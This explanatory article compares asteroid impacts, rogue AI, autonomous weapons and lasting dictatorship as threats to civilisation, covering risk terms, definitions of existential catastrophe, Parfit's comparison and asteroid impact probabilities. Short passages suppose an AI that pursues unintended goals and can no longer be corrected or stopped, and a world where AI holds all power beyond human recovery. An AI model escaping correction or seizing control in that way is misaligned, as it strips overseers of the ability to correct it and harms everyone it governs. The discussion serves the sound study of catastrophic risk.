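# Asteroids, rogue AI, autonomous weapons and authoritarian politics compared as threats to civilisation

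## Four threats and the terms used to compare them

Researchers on catastrophic risk compare asteroid impacts, rogue AI, autonomous weapons and authoritarian politics as threats to civilisation. All four appeared, in some form, on a list of ten threats that the magazine WIRED UK published in February 2017. *Apocalypse, now?* (Benson, 2017), which drew on the work of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, gave AI "very high" priority, a tyrannical leader "medium", and AI-powered weapons and asteroids "low".

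Asteroids share the lowest of these ratings, although they are the only one of the four threats that has ever caused a mass extinction. The highest rating went to a technology that had never caused a disaster on anything like that scale. The ratings could still be right, but nobody can check them from the labels alone, because each label combines several judgements. An analyst could rate asteroids "low" because big impacts are rare, because most impacts would do only local damage, because no large object is due soon, or because astronomers are already handling the search. Those are separate claims about likelihood, severity, timing and what people can do, and evidence against one would not refute the others.

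Of these, likelihood is the easiest to read into a label by mistake. Benson introduced the list as covering how likely the threats are "to happen in our lifetime", so a reader is likely to take "low" to mean "unlikely". Yet it can be sensible to put a fairly improbable threat first if few others are working on it and extra work would help. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, describes this reasoning in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them put AI safety first because it was neglected and seemed tractable, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

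Timing is easier to state, and some lists include it. The World Economic Forum analyses risks separately for the current year, the next two years and the next ten, according to Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026*. Without a stated period, a rating of "medium" could apply to any of these, or to the next thousand years.

### The four threats

An asteroid is a rocky body in orbit around the Sun. Most that reach the Earth are small and break up in the atmosphere. A very large one would do much of its damage far from the crater. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed off the non-avian dinosaurs by throwing dust into the stratosphere, where it blocked the sunlight that plants need. Beard and Torres recount that many scientists doubted such global catastrophes happened at all until the rediscovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded them. The corresponding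 fear today is a run of failed harvests. Impacts leave craters and telescopes can find asteroids, so this is the only one of the four threats whose frequency researchers can estimate by counting.

Rogue AI means an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. A system with the wrong goal does not meet this definition if its operators can still switch it off and repair it. A rogue system need not be malicious. In a 2002 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that the makers of a machine far more intelligent than any person might give it the wrong goal. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. No catastrophe of this kind has happened on a world scale, so estimates of its probability rest on argument, experiments with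 existing systems and specialists' judgement.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The definition covers a drone that a soldier sends into an area to attack whatever matches a description, but not one that a soldier steers onto a target. The main difference from rogue AI is that an autonomous weapon may do exactly what its owner wants. The fear is that a few people could use such weapons to kill a great many, or that fighting could spread faster than governments can stop it. WIRED's phrase "AI-powered weapons" is looser, since AI can also advise a commander who still makes the decision. The Global Challenges Foundation's more recent *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* lists this related danger, AI in military decision-making, with near-Earth asteroids among five of the biggest risks.

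WIRED's fourth entry was the tyrannical leader, but researchers are mostly concerned with the regime around such a person. Authoritarian rulers face no effective checks or means of removal, and totalitarian rulers also seek to control most of social and private life. Both kinds of rule have killed millions of people, but dictators die and many of their regimes have fallen. To threaten civilisation as a whole, a regime would have to spread further and last longer. The usual term for this durability is lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example of a catastrophe that the literature judges similar in magnitude to human extinction. The harm from such a dictatorship would build up over time, and there might be no single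 day on which the disaster happens.

### Hazard, probability and severity

People who study floods and earthquakes divide risk into parts, and the same division helps with larger dangers. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations, uses three terms. The *hazard* is the event or process that could do the damage. *Exposure* is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in its way. *Vulnerability* is the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more susceptible to harm. If an asteroid darkens the sky for two years, every country under that sky faces the same hazard, but a country with large food stores and a working government will lose fewer people than one with neither.

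WIRED's list names each danger by what would set it off. Beard and Torres call sorting risks by their first cause the "etiological approach", and they think it works when a small number of simple causal paths lead to the disaster. It suits asteroids well but tyranny rather badly, because the rise of a ruler whom nobody can remove depends mostly on how vulnerable courts, armies, elections and police are. In some newer work, researchers therefore start from the weaknesses of global systems and ask what might exploit them. The United Nations disaster-risk office's catalogue of 281 hazards (UNDRR, 2025) has separate types for extraterrestrial, technological and societal hazards, and the four threats would spread across all three.

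*Probability* is a number from 0 (it will not happen) to 1 (it certainly will), and in this field it is estimated in two ways. One uses frequency. If an event has happened about once every thousand years over a long record, and nothing relevant has changed, its chance in any one year is about one in a thousand. The other uses degree of belief, which is how confident a person is after looking at the evidence, and should be revised when new evidence comes in. This lets people put a number on something that has never happened, but the number can be poor. A percentage is more exact than "very high", but only as reliable as the evidence and reasoning behind it. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested in 2003 that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres credit his book with drawing attention to the subject but consider the estimate to be of little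 scientific value.

A probability also has to say what it is a probability *of*. The chance that an asteroid of a certain size strikes the Earth is larger than the chance that such a strike ends civilisation, because people might survive the strike with their institutions working. In symbols, for one particular event,

P(event causes collapse) = P(event) × P(collapse, given the event).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event has a 1% chance of happening in a century and a 10% chance of causing collapse if it does. Its contribution to the risk of collapse is then 0.1%. Two analysts who agree on the chance of the event can still differ a hundredfold on the result, because they disagree about how likely the event is to cause collapse. Quite a few disputes that seem to be about whether an event will happen are about this second probability.

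*Severity* is how much harm an event would cause. Analysts may measure it by deaths, the share of humanity that dies, the loss of working institutions, or how long the damage lasts, and a danger can score high on one measure and low on another. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 6–20 million people, roughly 0.1% of the world's population. They use the death of at least 10% of humanity as one threshold for a global catastrophe, which is about a hundred times as many deaths.

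Two terms describe the most severe risks. A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Thresholds differ by author, and Stauffer and colleagues describe their own 10% threshold as arbitrary. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. That wording follows Bostrom's 2002 paper, but some definitions are narrower. U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, for instance, limits the term to extinction. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and then ended would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. A permanent world dictatorship might be existential even if it caused far fewer deaths. *Civilisational collapse*, the worldwide breakdown of the institutions and systems that support large societies, may or may not be existential, depending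 on whether the survivors can rebuild.

### From an annual chance to a per-century chance

Analysts commonly compare these threats by their *per-century probability*, the chance that something happens at least once in a hundred years. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted estimates, for example, cover the coming century. Figures for natural hazards are often annual, so analysts have to convert them.

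Floods make a familiar example. A "100-year flood", as USGS's *Floods* explains, is one with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. It might seem to follow that one such flood is certain in a century. To find the actual chance, start with the years in which nothing happens. The chance of getting through one year without the flood is 0.99. The chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which comes to about 0.37. The chance of at least one flood is whatever remains, about 63%. For any annual chance p the rule is

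per-century probability = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

When the annual chance p is very small, multiplying it by 100 gives nearly the exact chance per century. An annual chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.995% a century, or about 1%. At higher annual chances, this shortcut gives too high a figure because it counts centuries with two or three floods more than once.

The formula assumes that the annual chance stays the same and that one year's result does not affect the next year's chance. USGS makes the second point about rivers, noting that a rare flood this year does not reduce the chance of another soon afterwards. Both assumptions are reasonable for asteroids, at least until someone learns to deflect them, but doubtful for the other three threats. The chance of losing control of an AI system depends on how capable the systems are and how well people have learned to supervise them, which both change from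 year to year. The chance of a lasting tyranny depends on what happened in the years before.

One can still calculate a per-century figure for such threats by using a different annual chance for each year, but the total doesn't show when the danger falls. A hazard with a steady 0.1% chance every year comes to 9.5% over the century, while one with a 2% chance in each of the next five years and none afterwards comes to 9.6%. They would appear side by side on a per-century list, but for a government choosing between them now, the second is twenty times as likely to occur this year.

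### Who makes the comparisons

Scientists worried publicly about the end of civilisation well before a field existed to study it. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in the 1980s researchers modelled the "nuclear winter" that smoke from burning cities might cause. Each group mostly studied the danger it knew. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all such dangers as one class. Research institutes followed: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (since dissolved), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, CSER in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

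The criteria for comparing threats have changed as new people entered the field. Beard and Torres distinguish three overlapping waves. Many of the early researchers were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. They cared about anything that might prevent a vast and advanced future, and concentrated on a small number of technological risks. Effective altruists then brought money, recruits and the habit of multiplying probabilities by the value at stake. A later group, with more people from disaster studies, earth science and public policy, is more interested in how global systems fail than in single causes. The later waves have not replaced the earlier ones, so two specialists who rank the same four threats may be answering somewhat different questions.

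Jehn and colleagues measured the growth by searching OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, in July 2024 for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents and grouped them by shared references. They then removed whole groups that used the words in another sense, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient, which left 1,105 documents for the review. The yearly output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, a count that still includes some false positives and papers that mention the subject only in passing.

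The count also misses a lot of research because it includes only work that uses the field's own terms. An astronomer can spend a career studying asteroid orbits, or a political scientist studying dictatorships, without using either phrase. Artificial intelligence and climate change are the two largest topics in the collection, while nuclear war, which scientists have studied for decades, does not form a separate group. The number of papers on a threat is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is, or even to how much people know about it.

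Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of the publications, and many of the most prolific writers work at a few institutes. CSER's *Wired UK article* (2017) names the four organisations covered in a magazine feature that year, three of which were at Oxford or Cambridge. When specialists in this field rank the threats in the same order, it may be partly because they have read the same work and share employers.

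## What counts as the end of civilisation

Two specialists can agree on the probability of every event and still rank the threats differently because they have different outcomes in mind, such as the number of deaths or the loss of everything people might have done over the next million years.

### Extinction and lost potential

Extinction is the narrowest test, and US law uses it, but researchers disagree about what counts as extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) report in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, that some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. They also describe a dispute over whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers or lost their free will.

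In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed a wider test. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, as a fatal car crash does to one person and genocide does to a people. He defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

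The word "permanently" excludes many disasters. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable in this sense, and so would a worldwide dark age that eventually ended. Bostrom meant only that humanity could recover from such things, not that they were acceptable.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives his later definition, which covers the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, and any severe and lasting loss of its chance to develop in a desirable way. The definition includes the word "premature" because humanity will presumably die out at some point whatever anyone does. Because it refers to intelligent life rather than humans, a species descended from humans, or even one that humans built, could carry the potential forward.

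The 2013 paper also divides existential catastrophes into four classes, based on "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. Humanity might die out before reaching it (human extinction) or survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation). It might also reach maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them (subsequent ruination). Bostrom acknowledges that calling a future flawed or ruined requires a value judgement.

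Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and distinguishes three outcomes. In *extinction*, no humans remain. In *unrecoverable collapse*, humans survive but cannot rebuild civilisation. In *unrecoverable dystopia*, civilisation survives in a terrible, inescapable form with "little or no value". Ord and Bostrom mostly agree, but not about every case. Bostrom would count a pleasant society that permanently stopped advancing at roughly today's level as stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, but it is hard to see which of Ord's three outcomes it would be.

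Both definitions treat potential as either destroyed or intact. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test this on a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If analysts call the takeover an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. But if analysts don't call it one, they exclude the sort of event they most want to prevent.

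Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If people later escape, expected value jumps back up, which they call an existential "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

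In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) suggests 90% as the cut-off for a "large fraction" of expected value, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. A regime with a 30% chance of escape would eliminate 70% of expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% cut-off but not at the 90% one.

### Counting deaths and other harms

A threshold based on deaths doesn't require guessing about the far future. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to what counts as a global catastrophe. It avoids the term "existential risk" because defining it means judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

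With a little over 8 billion people alive, a threshold of a tenth means more than 800 million deaths, and a stricter threshold of a quarter means more than 2 billion. Willis and colleagues discuss a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster-risk office that uses a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines meet that threshold. Cancer would meet it every year, which suggests that people who use it have sudden new events in mind. Willis and colleagues object that the threshold seems to leave out slow harms, which can also be very large.

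Most of the worst events of the last century killed between 10 million and 800 million people. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza barely show on a graph of world population. A researcher therefore has several past global catastrophes to study if the threshold is 10 million deaths, but almost none if it is 800 million.

Willis and colleagues keep the 10-million threshold but do not think deaths are enough. An event could kill relatively few people and still wreck governments and bring ordinary social life to a halt. They therefore assess four kinds of consequence:

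- **Mortality** is the rough number of deaths, on a scale that runs from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability** is disruption to the natural systems on which people depend.
- **Societal instability** is disruption to economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability** is the loss of such things as bodily health, ties to other people and control over one's surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

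For all of these except mortality, they consider how intense the harm is, how much of the world it affects and how long it lasts, up to "centuries or more". They admit that capability is the hardest of the four to define and do not try to measure it precisely.

### One version of each threat

The definitions lead to different conclusions about particular cases. In the first case below, an asteroid kills 99% of humanity and the survivors rebuild. In the second, AI systems hold all the power, nobody can take it back, and everyone lives comfortably. In the third, autonomous weapons destroy fifty cities. In the fourth, a dictatorship rules the whole world for 300 years and then falls.

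| Test | Asteroid kills 99%, survivors rebuild | AI holds all power, people live comfortably | Weapons destroy fifty cities | World dictatorship falls after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Permanent, drastic loss of potential | No | Yes, if most of a better future is gone | No | No |
| Extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia | No | Only if that life has little or no value | No | No |
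| Large loss of expected value | Yes, if recovery looked unlikely | Depends on which futures remain open | Probably not | Yes, if escape looked unlikely |
| A tenth of humanity dead | Yes | No | Only if the cities are enormous | Only if the regime kills that many |
| Four kinds of consequence | Severe on all four | Severe on capability | Severe on mortality and society | Severe on capability, for centuries |

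By the two tests of permanent loss, only the event in which nobody dies might be an existential catastrophe. The asteroid kills about 8 billion people but does not qualify, because the survivors, roughly as many people as now live in Germany, rebuild.

Civilisation might count as having ended even if people lived comfortably under AI control. Bostrom compares an outcome with what might have happened instead, and his 2002 paper gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a contented and tightly managed society, as an example of a world government that holds humanity back for good. Ord's dystopia has to be terrible, which a comfortable life may not be. Greaves raises the possibility that if intelligent beings that could feel replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The answer is clearer under the RAND categories, which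 include control over one's surroundings among the capabilities. People who lost that control to machines would have lost one of those capabilities, even if the machines treated them well.

Completely destroying the fifty cities would kill a tenth of humanity only if each held more than 16 million people, about twice the population of New York City. If each held 5 million, the deaths would total 250 million, or about 3% of humanity. Bostrom judged that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, and the same reasoning would apply here. Hunger and the breakdown of trade could kill many more people afterwards. Whether to count those deaths is a separate choice, and it can matter as much as the threshold.

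Ten or more generations would live and die under the dictatorship. It would reach the top of RAND's scales for both extent and duration, but it might do fairly well on societal stability, since a government that lasts 300 years is stable.

Suppose all four events were certain to happen, so that differences in probability didn't affect their ranking. A ranking by deaths puts the asteroid first, the weapons a distant second, and the AI world last. In a ranking by permanent loss, the AI world may come first, and the other three tie at zero. A ranking by lost capability could put the dictatorship above the destroyed cities. Other versions of the threats would also change the results. A dictatorship that never fell, or an asteroid that killed everyone, could join the AI world at the top of the ranking by permanent loss.

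### Parfit's comparison

Many people will find it perverse that the death of 99% of humanity might not qualify while the death of the last 1% always does. The best-known defence of this ranking is a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

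The argument needs four premises. Parfit states the first two in the passage, and the others are necessary to reach his conclusion.

1. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.
2. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if humanity survives, nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead.
3. After a war that killed 99%, the survivors and their descendants would rebuild and go on to have that history. After a war that killed everyone, nobody would.
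4. Future lives would mostly be good, their value adds up, and it does not depend on when people live or on whether they already exist.

Bostrom explicitly adopts the fourth premise as a simplifying assumption and estimates the result. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Going from peace to 99% dead would kill about 8 billion people. Killing the remaining 1% would add some 80 million deaths and, on these assumptions, prevent those 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number lost in the first step.

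The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose the long future has value F, peace would have secured it, and the survivors of the 99% war have a chance r of eventually recovering it. Leaving out the deaths in the war itself, which are tiny by comparison, going from peace to 99% dead loses (1 − r) × F, and going from 99% to 100% loses r × F. The second loss is greater only if r is more than one half. If the survivors had just a 10% chance of recovery, the 99% war would already have destroyed 90% of the expected future. Most people would then be right to rank the first loss as greater, though probably not for the reason they had in mind.

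Other critics reject the fourth premise. On a *person-affecting* view, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist do not suffer or miss anything, so their absence is not a loss to them. The step from 99% to 100% would then kill the remaining 1%, which is terrible but a far smaller loss than the deaths of the first 99%. Greaves is more cautious and says only that it is less clear what such views imply about extinction. She also mentions views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others on which humans harm animals so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement.

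Parfit himself saw a problem with simply adding up welfare, which seems to imply that a vast population of people whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. He called this the "repugnant conclusion". It makes the simplest version of the fourth premise uncomfortable to hold, though it does not refute his comparison of the two wars.

Some reasons for regarding extinction as especially bad don't depend on counting possible people. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited. These reasons make the death of the last 1% worse than the number of victims alone would make it, but not by anything like a factor of a million.

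This disagreement affects the four threats unequally. Someone who gives no weight to people who would never exist has little reason to think that an asteroid strike followed by rebuilding is much better than extinction, since nearly everyone alive at the time dies either way. They would still give weight to the people who suffer under a long dictatorship, because those people do exist. Greaves expects that even those who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad will regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. On such a view, lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction.

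### Whether a loss is permanent

Nobody has seen civilisation collapse worldwide, so there is no record from which to estimate the chance of recovery. In 2002 Bostrom was doubtful about recovery because earlier societies may have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, which survivors might need to rebuild modern technology. He allowed that surviving books and records could make rebuilding easier. By 2013 he argued instead that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not.

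Willis and colleagues grade how well researchers understand each step. They have high confidence that extinction is permanent and that humanity can recover from events too small to be catastrophes. They have medium confidence about recovery from catastrophes, since history offers some examples. They have low confidence about the remaining steps, including whether a catastrophe would lead to collapse and whether people would recover from a collapse.

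Willis and colleagues use "low confidence" to mean that their present understanding of recovery from collapse could easily change, not that recovery is unlikely. In terms of Parfit's comparison, nobody knows whether r is above or below one half, and a single good study might move the best estimate from one side to the other.

A collapse could also lead to extinction long after the event that caused it. Survivors might no longer be able to deflect an asteroid, or might still have dangerous pathogens without the institutions that once controlled them. An analyst who saw a few million people alive and farming fifty years after the collapse could wrongly predict either recovery or extinction.

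Even the people living under a dictatorship may not be able to tell whether it is permanent, and therefore whether it is an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a regime that AI technology has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and people continue to hope, reasonably given their evidence, that they will soon overthrow the regime. They have suffered an existential catastrophe without knowing it. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a dictatorship falls after 300 years, its subjects in the 250th year might still have had excellent reasons to believe that it would never end.

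The end of a regime does not prove that the loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a world regime that allows no escape and lasts for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins farming for decades and everyone starves. They place the existential catastrophe at the takeover, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Their expected-value test allows an analyst to make that judgement on the day of the takeover. But the analyst must first estimate the chance of escape, so the definition of the harm already depends on a probability, separate from the probability of the takeover itself.

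## Asteroids: a probability estimated from counted events

Counting past impacts gives an average rate for each size of asteroid. The estimated chance of an impact in the coming century can be much lower than that average, because astronomers can also look for asteroids and calculate their paths.

### Craters, telescopes and the average rate

Erosion and the movement of the crust have wiped out most of the Earth's old craters, so researchers count craters on the Moon. They divide the number of craters of a given size by the area and age of the surface, then scale the resulting rate up to the area of the Earth. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, applies the method to asteroids 100 km across, which he assumes would leave craters about 1,000 km wide. One formula fitted to the lunar craters gives about 3 craters of that size per billion square kilometres over 4 billion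 years. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so it should have had about 1.5 such impacts in that time, or 0.37 per billion years. Another crater model gives 0.03 per billion years. The two figures are so far apart because hardly any craters that large exist to count. The method works much better for smaller craters, which are plentiful.

A second method is to count near-Earth asteroids with telescopes and calculate how often objects on such orbits should hit the Earth. These asteroids have orbits that bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. For 100-km asteroids, Salotti extrapolates to one impact in about 30 billion years, or 0.033 per billion years, which is close to the lower crater figure. This agreement is reassuring because one method relies on evidence of past impacts and the other on asteroids now in orbit, although both are extrapolations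 at this size.

Small asteroids greatly outnumber large ones. Salotti uses a formula from a study for NASA, in which the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometres is

N(>D) = 1148 ÷ D^2.354.

The formula predicts about five times as many asteroids each time the minimum diameter is halved. It predicts five asteroids wider than 10 km, and astronomers know of four. But it predicts about 117,000 wider than 140 metres, more than four times NASA's current estimate. A single formula is convenient for rough work but can't replace counting at each size.

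Willis and colleagues give round figures for three sizes. The third column converts each interval into a per-century probability.

| Diameter | Average interval | Chance per century at that rate | Area devastated |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | 100 years | 63% | A city |
| About 300 m | 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | A country |
| About 3 km | 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | The whole world |

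A graph they reproduce shows an uncertainty of about a factor of two for each size, and possibly more for the largest objects. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists a 1994 estimate of one impact every 6 million years by asteroids at least 5 km wide. That would make them more frequent than the 3-km impacts in the table, so the two figures cannot both be accurate.

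Small counts also vary by chance. In 2024 astronomers discovered four small objects before they hit the Earth, and in 2025 they discovered none. *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, attributes the difference to small-number statistics rather than a change in the true impact rate.

### How many asteroids are still missing

In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, roughly 20% of the total, according to the magazine *Astronomy* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that 874 have been discovered and an estimated 50 remain to be found, so the search is about 95% complete.

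Researchers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered by simulating the search for them (Grav, 2023). They model the whole population, including the asteroids' sizes and orbits, and then model the major surveys to see which of the simulated asteroids astronomers would have found by now. The share found in the simulation, about 38% for asteroids wider than 140 metres, is an estimate of the share found in reality.

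Discoveries since then had raised that share to 45% by August 2025, when NASA's figures were 11,373 found and about 14,000 remaining. Congress had asked for 90% by 2020. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, will do much of the remaining work. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), its launch has been delayed from 2026 to 2028, and it will then need 10 to 12 years to reach the goal. Astronomers will therefore probably need until about 2040 to find 90% of the asteroids that could devastate a region.

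The total number of known near-Earth asteroids is a poor guide to the threat they pose. ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) gives the total as 43,227, of which at most about a thousand are wider than 1 km. It also lists 2,221 objects with some chance of hitting the Earth, though that chance is usually very low.

### From a sighting to a probability

A telescope image shows where an asteroid is in the sky at one moment. After a few nights of observations, many slightly different orbits still fit the data. Astronomers calculate where each orbit would take the asteroid. The impact probability is the share of orbits in which it hits the Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

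Further observations rule out some of the orbits. Radar is especially useful because the time an echo takes to return gives the distance, sometimes to within a few metres, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the Earth. ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) gives the example of the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to the Earth in 2029. Before March 2021, astronomers could predict its position during that pass only to within hundreds of kilometres, and a collision in 2068 was still possible. Radar observations that month helped reduce the uncertainty to a few kilometres and ruled the collision out.

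The biggest alert since Apophis came in early 2025 over 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 80 metres across. Heath reported in the magazine *Geographical* that its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 stood at 2.8% before new observations reduced it to 0.001%. A collision with the Moon that year remained possible until astronomers ruled it out using the James Webb Space Telescope, according to the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026).

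An asteroid's impact probability often rises before it falls sharply, even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose that the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the possible impact form a line 1.3 million km long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers about 1% of the line, and the impact probability is about 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to 450,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 2.8%. After a few more nights of observations, the line is shorter again and no longer includes the Earth, so the probability drops almost to zero.

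A 2.8% chance of impact should end in a miss about 97 times out of 100, though the public may take such a sequence for a false alarm. The asteroid's path was, for practical purposes, already determined. The 2.8% was a degree of belief calculated from the known measurement errors, and it changed because astronomers learned more. 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city but was far too small to threaten civilisation.

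### Ord's estimate for the coming century

In *The Precipice*, Ord combines the average rate with the results of the search. He puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide hits the Earth at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and cleared them, meaning that their calculated orbits will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years. If the missing 5% are about as dangerous as the rest, the chance for the coming century is

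1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000.

Both inputs are fairly well supported. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids of at least 1 km, or 1 in 5,000 per century. Interpolating between the RAND figures for 300 metres and 3 km gives roughly 1 in 11,000. By NASA's count, 50 of an estimated 924 asteroids (5.4%) remain undiscovered. Using these values in the same calculation gives a probability between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 200,000.

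The assumption that the missing asteroids are typical is harder to check. Large asteroids reflect more light, so those still missing are probably closer to 1 km than to 10 km. They may also have orbits that keep them out of view. The National Academies warn in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that astronomers may discover some objects only months or less before impact, and recommend that surveys continue after they meet their targets. New asteroids also drift in from farther out, but this takes hundreds of thousands of years or more, so it makes little difference over a century.

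The estimate fell twentyfold because astronomers looked at hundreds of large asteroids and found that none was going to hit Earth. Their observations did not change any asteroid's course. If they had found one on a collision course, the estimated probability for this century would have risen to nearly 1.

### From an impact to the end of civilisation

The figure of 1 in 120,000 is the probability of the impact alone. There is no record from which to estimate how often such an impact would bring down modern civilisation.

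The physical effects are easier to predict. For smaller impacts, NASA (2026) describes a model that simulates millions of cases with different asteroid properties and impact locations, and estimates how many people the blast, heat or tsunami would affect. Willis and colleagues say that an asteroid larger than about 1 km would cause damage worldwide through debris in the atmosphere and fires started by hot falling rock. It is much harder to predict whether governments would ration food, keep trading and avoid war once harvests failed. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, calls the human consequences deeply uncertain and says few people have studied them closely.

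An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs may not always cause a mass extinction. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, argue that the asteroid, about 9 km wide, did so much damage because it hit rocks rich in hydrocarbons and sulphur. Heating these rocks put soot and sulphate particles into the stratosphere, which cooled and dried the planet. By their estimate, only about 13% of the Earth's surface had enough hydrocarbon in its rocks for an impact to cause a mass extinction. The same asteroid would probably not have caused one if it had arrived a few hours earlier or later. However, even a milder cooling could be disastrous for humans, who depend on annual harvests.

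Researchers disagree about whether an asteroid of about 10 km would cause human extinction. Willis and colleagues expect that it would unless people prepare well in advance. Salotti thinks some places would still be safe enough to survive in, and uses 100 km as his reference size for extinction. An asteroid that large would release enough energy to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. At the average rates he considers, the chance of such an impact is between 1 in 33 million and 1 in 330 million per century. The chance for the next hundred years is far lower, because no near-Earth asteroid is close to 100 km across.

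Ord's view falls between these positions. He treats asteroids wider than 10 km as a serious extinction threat and is less sure about those of 1 to 10 km. He estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from all asteroids and comets this century at about 1 in a million. If all of that risk came from the 1 in 120,000 chance of a 1-to-10-km impact, about one such impact in eight would be an existential catastrophe.

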